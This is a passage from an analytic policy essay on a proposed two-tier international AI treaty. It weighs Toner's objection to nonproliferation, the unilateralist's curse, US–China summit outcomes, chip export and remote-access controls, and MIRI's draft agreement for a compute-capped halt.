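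Followers will also reach the capabilities that leaders have today. If danger depends on how capable a system is, a developer two years behind will face in 2028 the problems that the leaders face in 2026. It may face them more safely if the leaders have by then solved them and shared the solutions. Otherwise, time alone could shift most of the danger from leaders to followers, which would strengthen the case for exclusion.

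### Toner's objection

Exclusion seems most useful as a defence against misuse, but Toner (2025) argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that it cannot work for long. She accepts that AI may soon help people release new pathogens or disable power grids, that some people will try, and that a single attack could kill millions, but she disagrees that the answer is to prevent access indefinitely.

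Her argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of target. A frontier target is the most capable system at any given time, which keeps getting more expensive to train. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. That ability may be extremely expensive to develop at first, but the cost of reproducing it then falls quickly. Toner observes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

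Suppose a dangerous ability first costs $100 million to produce, and the cost falls to a third every year. After four years it would cost about $1.2 million, and after eight about $15,000. A treaty could perhaps stop other states from spending $100 million on computing without being noticed, but governments would have to watch universities, small firms and private homes to stop everyone from spending $15,000. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

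Nuclear non-proliferation required the IAEA, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Restricting advanced chips can similarly limit who trains the largest models, but it does much less to limit who runs a small model that has inherited the same dangerous ability.

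Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its general spread an "adaptation buffer", and she proposes using it to prepare. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, and they could help power companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. She supports limited delays in the spread of new capabilities because they lengthen the buffer.

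A two-tier treaty could provide such a delay. Toner exempts frontier policies from her criticism, and she thinks export controls on chips are much more realistic for limiting how many players can train the largest models. She also says her argument does not cover AI takeover, since society has little experience of adapting to machines more capable than itself. Her objection therefore defeats the claim that exclusion can permanently keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, but not the case for a treaty that slows the spread of those abilities or limits the number of frontier developers.

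How much the delay is worth depends on whether defence is possible. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic, because some emerging technologies, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to use for attack than to defend against. If they are right, more time would allow for some extra protective equipment but not adequate protection. Toner herself doubts that the buffers would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. She also mentions that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

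### How a permitted state can undo the exclusion

The buffer could also end abruptly if a permitted state or one of its companies gave away a dangerous model. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a model that costs millions of dollars to train may cost a few cents per use. A developer that publishes its weights therefore gives away the result of that expensive training, and nobody can recall the copies.

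Finke estimates that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the American ones. If that is right and a Chinese company published its best model, every excluded state would also be about seven months behind. They would still be obeying a ban on development, because none of them would have trained anything. An American company could shorten the lag further by publishing its own best model.

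Publishing weights also tends to weaken safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse suspicious requests and close an attacker's account, but it loses that power over anyone who has a copy. A two-tier treaty would need an equivalent of Article I of the NPT, which forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer their weapons. That rule would have to cover private companies and free publication as well as deliberate transfers between governments.

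Such a rule could still allow some open models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding case by case, with developers sharing more capable models where they have demonstrated safety and withholding them where there is a credible threat of misuse. The two leaders would have to apply much the same standard. If Washington forbade the release of a model and Beijing allowed a similar one, excluded states and terrorists would get the Chinese model, and the American restriction would mainly cause American companies to lose users.

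Permitted states also have commercial and political reasons to relax exclusion. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that their companies want to sell to the excluded countries, and that governments like to arm their friends and overlook their violations. The pressure to relax controls grows as the threat seems to recede. After the Cold War, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the strict committee through which Western states had controlled strategic exports. Exclusion might therefore become harder to maintain the longer it works, because politicians would have seen no disaster to justify it.

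### The unilateralist's curse

When several actors can each publish a secret, one actor's mistake is enough to reveal it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Whether or not they were right, their decision overrode that of all four governments.

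The general model assumes that N actors all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of some step, such as releasing a model, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Estimates contain random errors, so even a harmful step will look good to somebody if enough actors consider it. If each has a chance p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

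For example, suppose the true value of the step is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does is 29% with two actors, about 50% with four and 82% with ten. A treaty that reduced ten developers to two would therefore cut the risk of this kind of mistake by almost two-thirds. Exclusion does much better here than in the leader-heavy calculations because every actor is equally likely to go wrong.

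The actors can also reduce the risk without excluding anyone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how positive an estimate each actor should require before going ahead when others face the same decision. If true values vary about as much as the errors do, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. In the example above, two actors who used their threshold would make the mistake 12% of the time, and four who used theirs about 9%. Four cautious actors would be safer than two who trusted their own estimates, although higher thresholds would also block some useful releases.

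Governments and companies are less likely than the model's actors to be so careful, because they have aims other than the common good. A company that gains customers by releasing an AI model has a reason to release it even when it estimates the world would be slightly worse off. On the other hand, two leaders who read the same research and run the same tests will often make the same mistakes. Their errors would not be independent, so going from ten actors to two would help less than the formula implies.

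### Fewer draws from the urn

Even a reduced risk adds up if developers keep taking it. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls are white, meaning beneficial, but one may be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Emery-Xu and colleagues apply this image to a world in which the incentive to take risks never declines. They write that even with fewer actors taking risks, "eventually the world will draw the black ball from the urn".

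Suppose that one ball in a hundred is black and that each developer draws one ball a year. Ten developers would have a 63% chance of drawing a black ball within ten years, and two developers an 18% chance. The two would reach 63% after fifty years. Exclusion would therefore delay that level of risk by forty years, which is a long time, but it would not remove any black balls.

For AI, the delay would probably be shorter. Excluded states that follow the leaders mostly reproduce abilities that the leaders already have. The permitted states make most new discoveries, and they would continue at about the same pace. If eight followers together made only a fifth of all new discoveries, excluding them would lengthen the expected wait for a dangerous discovery by a quarter. Exclusion would also leave fewer actors able to misuse what the leaders had found, which might be the more important benefit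 for some dangers.

If the percentages in the leader-heavy case applied anew to each generation of AI systems, the chance of a catastrophe within five generations would be 77% without a treaty and 65% with the followers excluded. Excluding the followers and halving the leaders' risk would lower it to 40%, but the chance would still rise with every further generation.

The cumulative chance of a catastrophe need not keep rising towards certainty if each generation is safer than the last. Suppose that exclusion cuts the risk in the first generation to 19%, and that the risk then halves with each generation. The chance of a catastrophe ever happening would be only about 33%. Bostrom accepts that buying time can help in this way, by giving protective technologies a chance to arrive before the dangerous ones or soon after them. He recommends slowing harmful technologies and speeding up protective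 ones, but cautions that this is no solution if adequate protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction. A two-tier treaty that placed no limits on its permitted states would let them use all of the extra time to build stronger systems.

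## How a two-tier treaty would change the contest between Washington and Beijing

The treaty would partly determine how hard the United States and China push in that extra time, because it would change what each gains by competing. With fewer states trying to catch up, both might take more care, and policing the excluded states together might make them less suspicious of each other. But other states might rush to join the top tier before it closed, and the two leaders might compete to supply the states left outside. The United States also restricts China's access to advanced chips, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty that permits China to keep developing AI.

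### The contest in December 2026

The American lead in models is fairly short. Finke put it at about seven months, and Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. The lead in chips seems much longer. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, calls China "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Bessent has an interest in presenting American controls as a success, but his estimate and Finke's could both be right, because Chinese developers also use American chips.

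The best American AI chip that China may buy, under licence, is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. The rules on renting better chips abroad were unclear. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore hope to rent it in a foreign data centre, for example in Malaysia.

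The bureau filed a rule on 16 November 2026 to close this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

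That is very little for frontier AI. Suppose each chip performs at most 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. Then 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the domestic rules in Belfield's proposal apply extra scrutiny. A company could not easily get round the limit by dividing a training run between sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers computing power used by intermediaries to train models for Chinese companies, and that it treats a supplier as knowing who rents its customer's chips if the customer won't say. Still, a shell company with well-hidden owners might deceive both the data centre and its supplier.

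Washington and Beijing describe their aims differently, but a two-tier treaty would be hard to reconcile with either position. It would be international regulation, and Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports. He has also said that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a report on his press conference by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general, including systems far short of superintelligence.) The treaty would also reserve the technology for a few states. Xi criticises this, saying that AI's development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and China wants the United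 Nations to have the central role in governing it.

### What the 2026 summits agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The September meeting produced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House announced the channel in a statement (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November, but it is unclear whether it has. According to China's account, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

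The incident channel still needs working rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. A likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Such a hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not make accidents less likely.

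After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military action. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. According to the same article, the American side has not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. The Chinese foreign ministry's account says only that AI should stay under human control and does not mention limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

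Trump then told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them. So far, the two leaders have announced no limit on how large a model either country may train or how soon. Bessent stressed that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

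More may follow in December. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the two presidents to meet again at the G20 summit, which is on 14 and 15 December according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). The issues left unresolved in Shenzhen mostly concern trade, including a tariff truce that expires on 10 January 2027. In the autumn, McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

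### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues think China is probably not trying to reach superintelligence first, although many in Washington assume it is. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", since it is not obviously talking or behaving in public as though it wants to beat the United States there. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who calls the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

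Rendall and colleagues accept that some of the people telling this story believe it. But much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which they compare to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats, as in the missile gap. Those groups also had privileged information and stood to gain from competitive policies. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, because it allowed H200 chips to go to China.

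China's declared priorities fit this reading. The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that China emphasizes affordable open models and the use of AI in manufacturing and robotics, while American companies focus on artificial general intelligence. Chinese companies have also ordered few H200 chips, according to Bessent, whereas a country in a desperate race and short of computing power would surely buy as many as it could.

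Bessent attributes the lack of orders to China's effort to build up its own chip industry. If he is right, the missing orders show only that Beijing is willing to progress more slowly now to be independent later, which would suit a government planning for a long race. China can use AI widely in industry and still be interested in the frontier. Staying about seven months behind the best American models also takes serious effort, though less than leading does, because a follower can copy what has worked. Public statements can't establish what a government is doing in secret. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to China's public behaviour, and they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence.

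The most useful evidence would be how Chinese developers use large supplies of chips. They are probably racing for the frontier if they put most of the chips into a few enormous training runs, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's view becomes more convincing if they use them to serve customers. The American controls make this evidence harder to get, because a developer with few chips may have no choice about how to use them.

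If China isn't racing, it may accept limits fairly readily, but a treaty that named it as one of two states allowed to build superintelligence could persuade its leaders that superintelligence was worth building. Rendall and colleagues fear that talk alone could have a similar effect, with China feeling compelled to race if the idea of a race took hold. A place in the top tier would change China's intentions much less if it is already racing.

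### Slack from having fewer pursuers

The most hopeful argument for exclusion is that a leader with fewer competitors has more room to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in 2024. He wanted the United States to compete hard for a "healthy lead" and then use part of it for safety, for example by doing extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage. The United States could also use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime.

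Rendall and colleagues raise several objections to his plan. China might start a war before the American lead became decisive. The United States would also have to frighten China into accepting its rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. Finally, the American government would have to want to use its lead for safety, but the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI and shown little concern about alignment.

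A two-tier treaty that admitted China would avoid the first two problems because it would not try to leave China behind. For the same reason, it would create little slack. Trump described the United States and China as the only leading players, with the United States first. If he is right, the treaty would remove from the race only states that neither leader was worried about, and in the simplest race models, removing them doesn't change how much care the leaders take.

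Companies also face pressure from competitors in their own country. American companies compete with one another, as Chinese companies do, and a treaty that permits a state to develop AI does not reduce the number of companies developing it there. If the best American model is seven months ahead of the best Chinese one, any American company less than seven months behind the leader is a closer competitor to it than any Chinese company is. The leader could not slow down just because a laboratory in France or South Korea had closed. A government could remove this pressure by taking charge of its companies, but the treaty would not require it to do so.

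Excluding other states might later ease the pressure on Washington and Beijing to race, but for the next few years they would mainly be concerned with each other. If the cost of reaching today's frontier keeps falling, more states could approach it in the 2030s. With a treaty already in force, the two leaders would not have to race to stay ahead of them.

### A rush to qualify

States could not rush to qualify for the NPT's top tier, because the cut-off date had passed before the treaty opened for signature. A treaty with a future deadline would give states a reason to do what it restricts before the deadline arrives. Something like this happened before the treaty banning all nuclear tests. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, and China kept testing until July 1996. Both signed the treaty that September.

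A treaty deadline can make it rational for a state to skip safety work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 40% chance of training a frontier model by a certain date and could raise this to 70% by skipping safety work, but the added risk would be equivalent to a loss of 12 for the state. Without a treaty, missing the date only means being late, a loss of 10, so rushing saves an expected 3 and isn't worth the risk. If missing the date means permanent exclusion, a loss of 100, rushing saves an expected 30 and is worth the risk, even though the state's technology and its view of the danger haven't changed.

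The United States and China would pass almost any test for the top tier, so neither would need to rush to qualify. India is more likely to do so. The Daily Jagran reports that India has trouble getting advanced technology and powerful models, but has started a national programme to expand its computing power and develop its own models. India also refused to sign the NPT, which closed its top tier to later entrants. If the Indian government expected an AI treaty to do the same, it would have a strong reason to qualify before the top tier closed.

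A rush by third states to qualify could still make Washington and Beijing compete harder. Each would want its own allies to qualify and the other's to fail. Each might send chips and engineers to its allies before the deadline, in which case the treaty would have encouraged the spread it was meant to stop. If the treaty also based each leader's future allowance on what it had built by a certain date, both would try to build as much as they could before then.

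Negotiators could prevent most of this by naming the permitted states or by setting a qualifying date earlier than the first news of the talks. They could also admit states by the quality of their regulation, as Belfield and O'Keefe propose. Governments would then hurry to write safety rules and pass inspections, which would be a much better race provided the inspectors were strict. But a closed list of named states would give India the same grievance as the NPT did, and India might stay outside the treaty altogether.

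### Competition for the excluded states

Excluded states would still want to use advanced AI, and under a two-tier treaty they would have to get it from a permitted state. The United States and China are already competing for these customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the United States is committed to promoting American technology around the world for legitimate commercial purposes, even while announcing new restrictions. Xi has offered to help developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, he also proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform as an alternative to expensive or closed Western systems.

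The treaty would make these customers more valuable by banning local development. A country that cannot build its own frontier model will probably stay with its supplier for years, since its ministries, banks and hospitals will have built their systems around that supplier's products. The supplier would gain revenue for its next model and influence over a government that could not easily leave. If the leading supplier fell six months behind, it might lose such customers permanently, so it would have another reason not to spend six months on testing.

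How much this would speed up the race depends on what the customers want. If they want the most capable model, each leader must stay at the frontier to win them. If they mostly want cheap and dependable services in their own languages, the competition will depend on price and reliability, and a company could do well with last year's model. China's emphasis on affordable open models suggests that it expects many countries to want such services. National security customers are more likely to want the most capable model, because an army or an intelligence service will worry that its neighbour has something better.

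The competition would also test how strictly Washington and Beijing enforced the ban. China's open models are one of its main attractions for developing countries, but it would have to stop publishing the most capable ones if the treaty forbade their spread. Xi has warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", so he would find it awkward to tell those countries that they had to rent the technology from one of two suppliers. The United States has a different problem, because Trump says he won't allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Some excluded states might therefore have to depend entirely on computers in another country, and a Chinese offer to build locally could look more attractive.

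Washington and Beijing could limit this competition by agreeing on common terms of supply, such as which models to offer and how to check what customers do with them. Without common terms, each would be tempted to win customers by offering a little more than the other thought safe.

### Policing outsiders together

Enforcing the ban might also lead Washington and Beijing to cooperate. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the NPT as collusion between the superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and each was better placed to restrain its own allies.

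The logic resembles that of a cartel, in which competing firms all profit if none of them floods the market. Suppose each superpower gains 3 points if one of its allies gets nuclear weapons and loses 5 if one of its rival's allies does. Each would be tempted to arm an ally whatever the other did, but if both did so, each would end up 2 points worse off than if neither had. They can both refrain if each can see what the other supplies and respond in kind.

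The nuclear record offers good evidence of this sort of co-operation. In the mid-1960s the United States gave up its plan for a nuclear-armed fleet shared with its European allies, which Moscow opposed because it would have brought West Germany closer to nuclear weapons. That helped the two governments agree on the identical draft treaties they submitted in August 1967. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, and pressure from both superpowers and several other governments led South Africa to abandon the site. From 1975 the superpowers also met other exporters to agree on common conditions for selling nuclear technology.

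But this co-operation did not slow the build-up of their own arsenals. The Soviet arsenal was still growing when the two governments dealt with South Africa and agreed on export conditions. Their strategic arms talks did begin soon after the NPT, and officials who had negotiated one agreement may have found the next one easier. But the general easing of tension in those years could equally explain both the treaty and the talks.

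There are signs that Washington and Beijing share an interest in controlling dangerous AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. China has also called for joint work against misuse. In Shenzhen, the United States, China and Russia agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and nonproliferation. All of this is still only talk, and most of it concerns criminals and terrorists, whom both governments already dislike. Denying AI to their own partners would be much harder. China would have to refuse frontier systems to Russia, and the United States would have to refuse them to Britain, Japan and Israel, or persuade China to let those countries into the top tier.

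Cheating would also be harder to detect than in the nuclear case. A reactor or an enrichment plant takes years to build, and a shipment of thousands of chips is a physical object, but a copy of a model's weights can reach an ally overnight. If neither country could tell whether the other was secretly supplying its allies, joint policing might produce accusations instead of trust.

Even so, joint policing could help without requiring trust. To stop dangerous systems from spreading, officials from both countries would have to agree on which systems were dangerous and how to test them. McGuire thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI. If each became convinced that it might lose control of its own systems, it would have a selfish reason to slow down and would know that the other had seen the same evidence.

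### Chip controls on a permitted state

Restricting chip exports is the main tool of non-proliferation for AI, and the United States is using it against China, which it would have to admit to the top tier of a two-tier treaty. The November rule introduced licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because American officials fear that the chips will end up serving China, not because they expect those countries to build superintelligence themselves. Under a treaty that permitted China and excluded Malaysia, Malaysia's own AI projects would become the reason for the licences, and Chinese companies would be allowed to rent computers there.

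The same rule repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the closest thing to a tiered system in American law. The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers by how freely they could buy advanced chips, with China at the bottom. The government never enforced it.

If the United States dropped its export controls on chips when the treaty came into force, Chinese developers could buy the best chips, and the gap between the two countries would probably narrow. Shrinking the gap from seven months to four would cut the American advantage from a factor of 3.4 to 2 if capability doubled every four months. In most of the race models, a leader with a smaller advantage takes less care. The United States would also be giving up its easiest way of punishing China for breaking the treaty, because it could not recall chips it had already delivered.

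If the United States kept the controls, China would have less reason to join. It would have to stop publishing its most capable models and police its partners while the United States, also in the top tier, kept trying to hold it back. Global Times reports that Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, believes Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks jointly while the United States keeps its technological advantage.

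The NPT suggests that China might join anyway. The United States and its allies denied the Soviet Union advanced computers and other strategic goods throughout the Cold War, and the Soviet Union still signed. It already had nuclear weapons and did not need American help to make more. The treaty gave it a promise that West Germany would never have any. China might similarly value a treaty that kept Japan or India from building frontier AI. But China is still trying to produce chips that match the American ones, so the export controls affect it more than the embargo affected the Soviet bomb programme. Japan would also remain an American ally with access to American models, so excluding it would protect China less than keeping West Germany non-nuclear protected the Soviet Union.

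Access to American chips could decide whether China joins the treaty. Suppose that China would lose 5 units of value by joining, but gain 3 from its neighbours' exclusion and 4 from access to the chips. It would then join only if the chips were part of the bargain. Now suppose that Chinese chips improve until access to American ones is worth only 1. The gains would total 4, and China would refuse even with full access. American bargaining power would decline as China's chip industry grew, and the export controls give that industry its best reason to grow. Trump seems to recognise this. He would rather sell China only older chips, and told reporters that if the United States does not sell them, "they'll make them themselves".

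One possible compromise is to sell China older chips, which would keep its hardware a generation or so behind. The United States already offers the H200 on roughly these terms, but Bessent's report of few orders suggests that China has little interest. China may fear depending on a supplier that could cut it off. To win China over, the United States might have to offer its newest chips or a binding promise of continued supply.

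American politics makes such a promise hard to believe. The November rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. The commerce secretary has favoured selling chips to China. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Democrats are preparing to push for tighter controls when the next Congress meets in January. China also has leverage. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. Beijing might therefore prefer to trade minerals for chips without taking on treaty duties.

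The two countries could still exchange chips for restraint in stages. The United States might release a limited number of newer chips each year that China kept its most dangerous models from spreading, and stop if China failed to do so. Neither side would risk much at each step, and the gap between them would narrow slowly enough for Washington to notice a problem. This would ease the rivalry only if American officials came to see a China well supplied with chips as less dangerous than an isolated one, and they are now trying to cut off its supply.

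### Which effects would come first

Most of the effects that intensify the race would come early. States would rush to qualify before the treaty began, and the leaders would start to compete for clients as soon as other states had to choose a supplier. The United States and China would have to settle their chip dispute even earlier, before China joined. The calming effects would take longer. Having fewer pursuers would relieve little pressure on the leaders until other states came close to the frontier, and joint policing would take years to produce shared standards and personal contacts.

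Good drafting could remove much of the rush before the treaty took effect, and an agreement on terms of supply could moderate the competition for clients. But Washington and Beijing would still care more about each other than about the excluded states, however the treaty was drafted. A two-tier treaty with no limits on the leaders would therefore probably leave their contest about as intense as it is now, and somewhat more intense in the months before it took effect. Of the treaty's effects, joint policing is the most likely to calm the contest in the long run, especially if it convinced both governments that their own laboratories were dangerous.

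## Agreed limits on the two leaders

A treaty could restrain the United States and China more directly by limiting what each may build. The two countries have never negotiated such a limit, but three recent proposals describe one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill sketched a global convention in a note for Forethought, a research organisation. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario also known as "Plan A", that July.

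### What a limit could cover

The simplest limit is a compute cap. Inspectors can count chips, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that governments are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. But researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. The MIRI draft uses an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, in just over four years a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 10^26 today. To keep capability constant, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds a year. A cap that started at 10^24 operations would be close to 10^22 after four years, which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform in about nine days.

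A ban on research into better training methods would slow this erosion, but inspectors can't count ideas as they count chips.

The two countries could instead agree on a common pace, for example by letting the largest permitted training run double each year. Both could keep making progress, and in Gan's model a common rule for all labs reduced the risk much more than removing some labs did. But the two countries would have to keep measuring how capable each new system was and agreeing on how fast was safe. Both would give up the most under a halt, but a halt is easier to define because any large new training run would violate it.

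### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* combines a compute cap with research bans to produce something close to a universal halt. The halt would last until researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems, which might take decades. The table lists the agreement's rules on training. The last column shows how long a run would take on sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility.

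| Training run | Rule | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring | One week to two years |
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned | More than two years |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned | More than ten weeks |

This is a low cap. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 estimates that about 30 models had used more than 10^25 operations by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, so the largest permitted run would be less than a tenth the size of GPT-4's. MIRI's researchers chose a cautious figure because nobody can predict how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous system, and they kept it in the conference version of 2026. People could keep using existing models, and the draft allows exceptions for purposes such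 as medicine and self-driving cars.

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, make it possible to spread training across many small sites, or improve AI chips. Its commentary gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such advance could undermine a compute cap with little warning.

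The United States and China would have equal duties. Each would have to register its larger chip clusters within 120 days and move them into monitored sites. Any training run in the middle band in any member country would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese on-site inspector. The two countries would also make up the Executive Council, at least at first, and each could veto its decisions. Other members would have less say, but the caps would apply to everyone, unlike the NPT's ban. The sacrifices would still be unequal, and MIRI's researchers concede that the United States would give up its technological lead.

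If one country suspects another of hiding a project, it can ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours of the council's order. But the council has to agree unanimously, and the draft does not take away the vote of a member under suspicion, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI used as a model, avoids this problem by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

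MIRI's draft partly makes up for each leader's power to veto inspections by stationing inspectors permanently in declared data centres and having both countries gather their own intelligence. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence could also sabotage or attack a project without the council's consent. It would be safer to let either leader order an inspection of the other than to let them block inspections but not attacks.

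### Non-proliferation beneath the halt

Restraint by only the two leaders would not last long. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next developer elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The draft therefore adds non-proliferation rules to stop outsiders from taking the lead.

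In a separate post, MIRI explains how a coalition could do this before every country had joined. It would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, and even members would need both leaders' consent to buy chipmaking machines. Non-members could still rent computing power inside the coalition, but monitors would check what they ran on it. As Belfield also argues, the supply chain is narrow enough for these controls to work. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

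Researchers might take their knowledge abroad. To discourage this, members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere, and would pay for former AI developers to move into safer work. The coalition would give countries that joined access to its computers and help them pay for monitoring. It could bar imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, impose sanctions on them, and sabotage any of their projects that came close to superintelligence.

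These measures would work best against countries with few chips. MIRI accepts that countries with very many chips must join. It also admits that research by non-members might eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power, though it thinks this would take a state with few chips many years. If such a state had a hundredth of the computing power and kept up the recent rate of improvement, it would match the frozen frontier in just over four years. It would probably take much longer, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

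The draft would also require a country that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and spend that time helping to make its large chip clusters harmless. This might bind a small member, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China disabling its own data centres because the other asked it to.

### Plan A and MacAskill's convention

Plan A would allow AI to advance under joint control. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries make their agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

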